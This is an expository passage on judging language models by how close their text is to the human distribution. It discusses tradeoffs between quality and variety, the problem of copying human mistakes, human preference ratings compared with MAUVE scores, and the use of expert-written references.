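Measuring how close a model's text is to the human distribution has an advantage over scoring quality and variety separately, because the distance shows when a model has improved one at the expense of the other. This matters most when people use the model's output as a whole.

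Suppose 60% of a population supports a policy, and a researcher surveys a model instead of people. A model that always answers yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers yes 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model is more accurate on individual answers, but a survey of its answers would show unanimous support, while a survey of the second model's answers would show the correct 60%.

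Hashimoto and colleagues argue that dialogue and stories need variety too. In their view, these tasks require a model to be able to produce every good response in the reference, while other tasks require only one. A publisher who asks for a hundred stories will notice a lack of variety that a reader who asks for one may never see.

### When people are a poor model

Typical human text contains mistakes, and a model that matches it will make them equally often. Suppose 30% of the answers people post to a medical question are wrong. A model that gives only the correct answers, in the same relative proportions as people do, has a total variation distance of 0.3 from human text. A model that also gives the wrong answers, as often as people do, has a distance of zero. The second model therefore scores better, even though the first would be better for a patient.

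Variety has little value in some tasks, such as translation. Someone who wants a proof of a theorem loses nothing if the model gives everyone the same proof, but a comparison with all the proofs mathematicians have written for that theorem would count this as a severe coverage error.

Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding systems for imitating people can be dangerous, though they call such imitation the ultimate goal of open-ended generation. They also encourage research on telling machine text from human text. These two aims eventually conflict, because a model that reached a total variation distance of zero from human text would defeat every detector. People who use such a model to deceive others would benefit too. Ren and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models can ever get that close.

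### Do readers want human text?

If readers always preferred the most human text, an evaluator could use closeness to human writing as a measure of quality. But when Franca and Tong had people compare 35-word openings for fluency and coherence, two text generators came out ahead of real web pages. Here are the four highest-rated sources, on the Elo scale used for chess players:

| | Rating by people | MAUVE |
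|---|---|---|
| ELF-M | 1628 | 0.862 |
| Plaid | 1594 | 0.896 |
| Real web pages | 1555 | 1.000 |
| LangFlow | 1552 | 0.818 |

On the usual Elo scale, these ratings mean that people would choose ELF-M's opening over a real one about 60% of the time, and Plaid's about 56% of the time. Each source was in only about 46 comparisons, so a win rate has a standard error of around 7 percentage points. People may therefore like real text as much as either generator's text, or more. All four language models that Franca and Tong used as judges ranked real text first.

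Even a reliable preference for ELF-M would be little evidence of how close its text is to human text. The raters judged quality, and real web pages are often badly written. They also couldn't see what ELF-M leaves out. Chakrabarty and colleagues' literary excerpts provide better evidence that preference and closeness differ, because general readers tended to prefer machine text that a detector easily identified.

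### Using experts as the reference

The reference doesn't have to be typical human text, although the objection about mistakes assumes it does. Hashimoto and colleagues point out in a footnote that an evaluator can instead use the distribution of text that experts would write. For the medical question, the reference would be doctors' answers. The formulas stay the same, and a model still has to produce the full range of good answers to get a perfect score, but it gains nothing by repeating popular errors.

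Such a reference is hard to collect. MAUVE needs a few thousand texts from each source, and doctors write far fewer careful answers to patients than members of the public post online. HUSE needs fewer texts, but its crowdworkers probably can't judge what is typical of a cardiologist's advice, so the evaluator would have to pay experts to rate the texts.

The evaluator also has to decide which experts to include, and their writing varies by country and field, as journal abstracts do. Experts make mistakes too. If a model gives a correct answer that no expert in the reference would have given, the metric counts it as a quality error.
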